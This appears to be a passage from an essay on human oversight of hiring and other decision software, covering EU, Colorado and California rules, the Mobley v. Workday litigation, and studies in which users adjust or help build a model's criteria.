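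Article 14 gives the overseer no say in the criteria. Other parts of the Act require developers to write the criteria down, which makes it easier to trace who chose them but does not give the overseer a say either. The technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how much the various parameters matter. Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure, which could expose the use of past staff turnover as a stand-in for loyalty. But this documentation is for regulators. The employer receives instructions for use, and the recruiter may see only what the employer passes on.

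These duties were due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight found that many of the assumptions behind such rules are too optimistic about how people monitor automated systems. A rule can require that a person be able to notice when a system is failing, but few physicians in the heart-sound trial noticed without prompting.

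### Colorado's presumption

Colorado instead requires an employer to produce evidence that its reviewer acted independently. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the law also covers tools that guide or assist a person, provided that their output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

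Influence is hard to prove, because the applicant can't see what was on the recruiter's screen or know what the recruiter would have done without it. On 19 November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules that shift the burden of proof to the employer. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process", the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter).

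The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes whether that person independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, whether they had enough time, authority and knowledge of the subject to do so, and whether their decision went against the output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the scores while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

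This means an employer has to document the cases where its staff agree with the software. Child protection teams in Douglas County explained their decisions only when the score differed from their own judgment. A Colorado employer that did the same would have little evidence of human judgment in the cases where staff and software agreed. Recruiters could create a record by writing down their own assessment before they see the score. In experiments, this also helped people use good advice, though it did not protect physicians from bad advice.

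The rules are also in tension with the reason employers buy screening tools. Staney points out that recruiters use the tools to get through a list faster, while the rules treat enough time for review as part of the evidence. At the large European company in the earlier study of screening order, recruiters aimed to spend about a minute on each candidate. An employer in Colorado with the same target would have to argue that a minute was reasonable.

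The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool. An employer that fails to rebut it hasn't necessarily discriminated, but must tell rejected applicants what role the tool played and respect their rights to information, correction and review. The test for rebutting the presumption depends entirely on how the recruiter reached the decision. A recruiter who studies A's application for half an hour and applies a retention weight set by the vendor could rebut the presumption just as well as one who chose the weight.

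### A second decision by a person

A rejected job applicant in Colorado can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law. The employer must first send the applicant a description of the tool's role within 30 days. Staney reports that if the applicant requests a review, the employer has 10 days to confirm it and 45 days to complete it. AI "may not assist" in the review.

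This right covers people whom the recruiter never saw. Candidate A, who fell outside the top 20, would have a person read the application without the software's ranking as a guide. Since the statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, A might well get an interview.

The reviewer still has to judge A by some standard. If the employer's guidelines favour continuous employment, a reviewer who follows them could reject A again without AI. If the reviewer learned what a "strong applicant" looks like from two years of fit scores, turning the software off for one case won't remove that idea. Even if A succeeds, the software will still mark down the next carer, who may not ask for a review.

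A's right to correct data has a similar limit. Applicants can have inaccurate facts corrected, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that the right excludes opinions, predictions, scores and protected evaluations. If the software recorded A's gap as three years instead of two, A could have that corrected. If it recorded the gap correctly but drew a poor conclusion from it, A could only ask for a review.

Nobody can yet rely on the state to enforce these rights. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged an earlier Colorado AI law, passed in 2024, arguing among other things that it violated developers' freedom of speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that under the order the state can't penalise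 violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

The legislature then replaced the 2024 law before it took effect. The order already covered this possibility. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explains that xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules, including rules under a replacement law. In early December, Staney said the new rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that enforcement was still on hold. Even after the order ends, only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies will have 60 days to correct a violation, and applicants will have no new right to sue.

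### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan explains as using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

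Both states consider much the same facts about a reviewer but start from different assumptions. California's definition excludes a tool if the reviewer is involved, while Colorado's law covers a tool if the reviewer has seen its score, unless the employer can show otherwise. The table applies both tests to the example of 200 applicants.

| What the recruiter does | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
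| Understands the score, reads the application and can reject the ranking | The rules don't apply | The law applies unless the employer can prove the review |
| Interviews the top-ranked applicants without reading anything else | The rules apply | The law applies, with no rebuttal available |
| Never sees the 180 whom the software ranked lower | The rules apply | The law applies, because the ranking settled the outcome |

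California's rules cover only businesses above certain size thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

Where California's rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business need not offer either if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception is one of the few places where what a criterion measures affects an applicant's rights. A skill score might qualify, but a predicted retention score might not, because it estimates how long an applicant would stay rather than how well they would work.

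### Objections from employers and from applicants' advocates

Business groups objected to Colorado's approach while the attorney general was still drafting the rules. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, said the state's threshold was significantly lower than California's and warned that it could disrupt routine employment decisions. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, argued that businesses could have as little as two months to build a review process with qualified, trained staff and access to the original evidence. The timing complaint is fair, since the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect, but it is less urgent because enforcement is suspended.

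The US Chamber of Commerce raised a more fundamental objection. The August draft, introduced by the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), applied the presumption only if the output also matched the final decision, and the October draft kept this condition. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) said the condition confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds.

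When most applicants are rejected, agreement between a recruiter and the software is weak evidence that one influenced the other. If each independently selects one applicant in ten for an interview, they will on average both reject 81 percent of applicants and both select 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent.

The adopted presumption no longer requires the decision to match the score. That answers the objection about correlation but broadens the presumption, which now also covers decisions that went against the score. An employer can use the disagreement as evidence in rebuttal. The change makes sense given the experiments, which found that people's choices shift when they see a recommendation. A score can also influence a decision that contradicts it, as when a recruiter distrusts the software and marks down the candidates it scores highly.

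The Chamber also asked the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, such as a minimum score for eligibility, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion. This request bears more directly on who sets the criteria than anything in the rules on human review. If an employer knowingly sets a cut-off and the software only applies it, a person has chosen the criterion. But the program at St George's also applied rules that a person had written, and many of the staff who relied on it didn't know that it penalised foreign names. Excluding fixed rules would also leave applicants with fewer rights in the cases where the criterion is easiest to explain to them.

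Advocates for applicants worry about the opposite problem. The privacy organisation EPIC welcomed the draft rules as a positive step but testified in October 2026 that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The rebuttal could have this effect if employers learn to produce standard forms in which every recruiter declares that they had time, expertise and authority. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for records of what reviewers actually considered and argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can object usefully. A record stating that the recruiter read A's references and discounted the career gap would be harder to fake, and more useful to A, than a signed declaration.

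How much applicants may see is in dispute. The October draft treated a tool's final score as personal data that people could request. The Chamber wanted employers to disclose only the categories of data behind the score, warning that people could use scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice addressed the same conflict by having a court or regulator examine the secret material, which protects the vendor while allowing its claims to be checked.

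### When a vendor can be liable

Discrimination law can apply to the criteria more directly. In the United States, a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, known as disparate impact, can be unlawful even if nobody intended the exclusion. For race and sex, the employer must then show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For age, it must show that the method rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier. If a penalty for career gaps excluded far more women than men, an employer would have to defend the penalty itself, even if a recruiter had carefully read the applications that got through.

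In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected one version of the argument that later human judgment can excuse an earlier screen. A state agency used a written test to decide which employees it would consider for promotion. About 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80 percent of White candidates. The agency then chose among those who passed and promoted 23 percent of all Black candidates and 14 percent of all White candidates. The Court held that this result did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person's opportunity to compete. Likewise, a fair choice among the 20 visible applicants would not excuse an unlawful screen that removed the other 180.

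*Mobley v. Workday* concerns who is legally responsible for such a screen. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

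In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it, as Mobley alleged. She distinguished Workday's software from tools such as spreadsheets and email, writing that it was "not simply implementing in a rigid way the criteria that employers set forth". According to the complaint, the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

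This distinction depends partly on where the criteria come from. A vendor whose program sorts a spreadsheet by the employer's minimum score is in a better legal position than one whose model has learned from past data to penalise a gap. The ruling doesn't require anyone to have chosen the penalty. Under it, a vendor also can't avoid responsibility just because a customer could have overruled its software.

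In May 2025 Judge Lin granted the age claims preliminary certification as a nationwide collective action, which lets people in a similar situation join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. It argued that employers used the tools too differently for a single case, but the judge found that the claims shared the question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older applicants. In March 2026 she also rejected Workday's argument that applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

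These rulings determined which claims could go forward but did not decide whether the software discriminated. Federal agencies might bring few such cases because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

### Overseeing the institution

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, argues that lawmakers rely too heavily on the person at the end of the process. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from several countries that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software. Others emphasise that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice. A third group requires officials' involvement to be meaningful,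 for example by requiring them to understand the system and have the authority to overrule it.

Green reviews evidence that people struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, notice its mistakes and override it in the right cases, and he finds little sign that training or explanations solve the problem. He argues that if people can't do what oversight policies expect, the policies make faulty software look safe, and an agency can adopt a controversial tool by promising that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, an official with little control gets the blame, a situation Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

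He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify in writing why one is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to provide evidence that people can do the task it gives them. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

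Green's proposal would move scrutiny to the stage when someone chooses the criteria. An employment service that wanted to direct training towards people with good job prospects would have to defend that aim before any caseworker saw a score. The Dutch agencies that automated student grants never had such a debate. The claim that a caseworker can override the score would also need testing. An agency could run a trial like the one in which Gaudeul and colleagues measured whether professionals corrected discriminatory advice.

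The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's first criticism suggests. Call screeners in Allegheny County caught some of the faulty scores, apparently because they could find the missing facts elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues, who set out four conditions for effective oversight, would conclude that success depends on what the reviewer can know and do. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could present evidence like Allegheny County's. But such evidence usually comes from using a tool, so an agency might need permission for a limited trial before it could show that its reviewers can oversee the tool effectively.

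Institutions can fail as well. A committee at St George's reviewed the admissions program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that rules for oversight should assume that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, as democratic constitutions do with officials. He suggests safeguards such as limited terms of office, group decisions and the possibility of challenge in court. These could apply both to the people who check individual outputs and to those who approve a system.

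Green wrote about governments, which answer to a public that could review their plans. A private employer has no such public, but German law gives its staff a comparable power. Under section 95 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council, which employees elect, needs the council's consent for guidelines on selecting people for jobs. If there are more than 500 employees, the council can demand that the employer draw up such guidelines. In 2021 the legislature made clear that the same rules apply when AI is used to draw them up. A works council could therefore reject a penalty for career gaps before anyone applied. But the council represents current employees, so an applicant like Candidate A has no vote in electing it.

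## Trials that let people change the criteria

A German works council can reject a selection guideline, but few people who work with decision software get to rewrite its criteria. In some studies, users could adjust a model's results, help build the model or edit the instructions it follows. Whether this gave them authorship of the criteria depends on whether they understood them, whether their changes altered later decisions, and whether they would have noticed if the changes had done nothing. Many of the studies instead measured people's willingness to use the software, which is easier to measure.

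### A small power to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and more accurate forecasts earned them a larger bonus. In the first experiment, 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

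A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could move the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Adjusting forecasts by two percentiles had almost no benefit in this task. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would have cut an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and the bonus was the same for any average error between 15 and 20. Yet almost as many people accepted a limit of two percentiles as accepted a limit of ten.

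People who chose the model made better forecasts, because it was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore advise managers to offer staff limited adjustments, which is sensible if the model is good and everyone agrees on what it should predict. But the same offer could win acceptance for a model with bad criteria. Suppose an employer lets recruiters move any applicant's total by two points. If Candidate B leads Candidate A by 74 to 55, a recruiter who prefers A can change the scores to 72 and 57, and B still gets the interview.

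A third experiment suggests that giving people a small power to adjust a model's forecasts can also make them less inclined to adjust them later. After a first round of forecasts, 30 percent of those who had been able to make adjustments chose to use the model unaltered in the next round, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this may also be because people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how inaccurate their own forecasting was. In the first round, people who could change the forecasts by at most ten percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could change them freely.

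None of these participants helped design the model. They learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, but not how it weighed the nine facts, and each adjustment they made changed only one forecast. They also had no reason to dispute the criterion, since everyone was trying to predict the same test result.

Letting people adjust a model seems to matter more to them than showing them how it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When they could adjust the model, 73.9 percent chose it, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not. Some participants also saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the forecasts. Of these, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those without graphs, a difference that could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues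 did not check whether anyone had studied the graphs, so understanding a model could still make a difference.

### A say in how the model is built

In a 2023 paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova compared outcome control with process control. Outcome control is a say in how a model's predictions affect the decision, as in the experiments with adjustable forecasts, while process control is a say in how developers make the model. Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the test of outcome control with participants from two online platforms, and let other participants choose the model's inputs or the algorithm that trained it.

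The earlier finding on outcome control only partly held. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. Having both outcome and process control worked no better than having either one alone.

This pattern is strange if people want to set the criteria, because inputs are closer to criteria than training algorithms are. An employer who removes commuting distance from a model has changed what can count against an applicant. Few people without technical training could predict how a different algorithm would affect an applicant. Either choice can affect every later forecast, but people can't tell whether their choice made a difference unless they can compare the finished model's forecasts with those of the model they turned down.

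Willingness to use a model is also a poor measure of control, because someone who has thought hard about the inputs may have good reason to trust the result less. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of forecasting software, describes evidence that people who choose a model and its settings can be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best. A low override rate may therefore mean that reviewers helped to set the criteria and have little left to correct.

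### Models that vote

The most ambitious trial took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, often based on convenience, and 20 percent of recipients received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted software to spread the food more fairly, so someone had to decide how much a recipient's need should count against the distance volunteers would have to drive.

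In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe how the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors made that decision over the course of a year. Each participant built a model of their own priorities:

1. The researchers selected eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation, mostly from earlier interviews with people involved in the service.
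2. Participants chose between 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. A program used their choices to learn how much weight they gave each factor.
3. Those who wanted to could also write explicit rules by assigning points to the factors. Many then judged more pairs, so that the program could update the learned model.
4. Participants saw both models as graphs, went through cases where the two disagreed, and picked the one that represented them better.

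Of the 15 people who completed all the steps, ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rules. One man kept his rules even though they matched only 76 percent of his choices on new pairs, compared with 90 percent for the learned model. He thought a policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

Building the models also changed some people's criteria. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing rules that size should not count. This resembles the criteria drift among people who graded a language model's output. The method of asking also affected which criteria people expressed. One employee's rules emphasised poverty and income, but the model learned from her choices between pairs emphasised travel time, because the pairs had reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model over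 the one based on her rules.

The models then voted on each donation using the Borda rule. With *m* options, a voter's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. The option with the most points wins. The table applies this rule to the three job candidates from the earlier example. Each of the three voters gives skill a different weight and retention the remainder.

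| Candidate | Voter with skill at 0.7 | Voter with skill at 0.3 | Voter with skill at 0.6 | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

C wins although two of the three voters prefer someone else. If the second voter were the employer and had extra votes, B would win only if the employer held more than 60 percent of the votes, assuming the other two split the rest equally.

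At 412 Food Rescue, all but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Only three of the charity's staff took part, so each of their models counted about five times as much as the model of one recipient organisation. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues relied on the recipient organisations' staff to represent them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

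Participants generally thought the result was fair, and several said it drew on more than the charity's viewpoint. Employees discovered that they had applied different criteria from one another, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than they had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also wondered whether others had put as much effort into their models as she had. She still considered the algorithm fair because people had built it together, and was glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice.

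Lee and colleagues tested the combined model in a simulation on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipients who received the least would have got about 20 percent of donations, up from about 5 percent under the dispatchers. The median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The charity had not yet used the model to send food.

These participants came much closer to setting the criteria themselves than the people who adjusted forecasts. They could see their criteria, test them on new cases and correct them, and their models would vote on every later donation. But each person had only a small influence. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody could gain from misstating their priorities, because the link between one person's model and any outcome is so indirect. For the same reason, a participant would struggle to notice if their model had been left out of the vote. The dispatcher's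 screen showed each group's average ranking of a recipient, but not the ranking from each person's model.

The participants also had to work with the options they were given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* critiques such methods, using the assignment of students to schools as its example. It argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. In hiring, a group of applicants could vote on how much a career gap should count but have no way to propose that the employer offer part-time jobs.

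### Rubrics that users can edit

Language models make it much easier to change a criterion, because people can write it in ordinary words. Criteria usually take the form of a rubric, which *Autorubric* (2026) defines as a set of criteria with descriptions of performance levels. Each criterion can have a weight, and the model can score each one separately. A recruiter could replace "continuous employment" with "no unexplained gap of more than two years", and the new wording would apply to every later application.

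A model may apply a rubric differently from how its writer meant it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which five language models scored texts using the same rubrics. The researchers broke the rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and measured how often the models disagreed on each. An editing model then clarified selected passages. Afterwards the models agreed more with one another, but no more with human judges than before.

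If a clearer rubric makes the scores more consistent, the models may still be misapplying the criterion, all in the same way, and an employer could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. In this experiment a model edited the rubric, so a recruiter who clarified their own might do better. To find out, the recruiter would have to score some applications by hand and compare those scores with the models' scores before and after the edit.

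Other tools aim to show users what their rubric does. With *iRULER* (2026), people write the rubric that a language model uses to score a piece of writing, see a score for each criterion, and explore how revisions would change the result. The researchers tested rubric writing and text revision in separate controlled experiments. They also observed people going through the whole cycle, but had no comparison group, so that part of the evaluation can't show how much difference it made to let people set the criteria.

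### Graders who set out to mark everything again

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with grading experience what they would need to oversee software that marks student tests. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists took part in four workshops. Each had 20 minutes to check the software's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the software's, but later said this was inefficient. Some participants felt useless or bored.

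Participants had a sample solution but couldn't see how the software had reached its marks, and several thought this made oversight harder. When the groups designed their own screens on paper, one group included a display of the software's general grading policy. Another left out a button for accepting individual marks, because such a button would draw people back into marking. Some participants preferred to ask the software to re-evaluate the tests, perhaps with new instructions, rather than correct marks themselves.

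That last design would let the overseer change the rule instead of a single result. An overseer who noticed that the software was too strict about spelling could change the instruction and have it mark all the tests again. The screen would immediately show how the distribution of marks had changed, so the overseer would know if the new instruction had made no difference. But the overseer could no longer correct one student's mark directly. Faas and colleagues collected paper sketches from a small group, and nobody has yet shown that people would oversee the software better with this design.

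### The cost of shared criteria

Participation on the scale of the food charity's trial takes a lot of time. The people who completed it spent at least four hours each in individual sessions, and eight others dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. Altogether, participants gave roughly 70 hours, not counting the researchers' much larger effort. That averages between two and three minutes for each of the 1,760 donations in the test, and the average would fall with every later donation. Overrides don't take less time per case as cases accumulate, because a reviewer has to examine each new one. But the charity's model had only eight factors, and Lee and colleagues say that models with hundreds would need new methods of explanation.

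Editing a rubric takes a few minutes, so every recruiter at a company could write their own. If 30 recruiters do this, each chooses their own criteria, but the company no longer treats applicants consistently. Voting on a shared rubric restores consistency, but each recruiter has only one of 30 votes. A recruiter who is outvoted on career gaps must then apply a penalty they oppose, much as they would if a vendor had chosen it, although they know where it came from and can argue for a change.

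An employer could keep one rubric and let any recruiter propose changes to it. It could test each change on past applications, put it through the kind of advance review that Green recommends for public agencies, and adopt it for all vacancies at once. This would be slower than letting recruiters edit the rubric freely, and some would probably stop proposing changes if the employer kept rejecting them.

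The timing of a change also matters. Suppose a recruiter reads 100 of 200 applications, realises that the rubric is too hard on carers, and changes it. The remaining 100 applicants are then judged by a different standard from the first 100. The employer can avoid this by scoring all 200 again, as the workshop participants wanted to do with the tests, if it has not yet sent any rejections.
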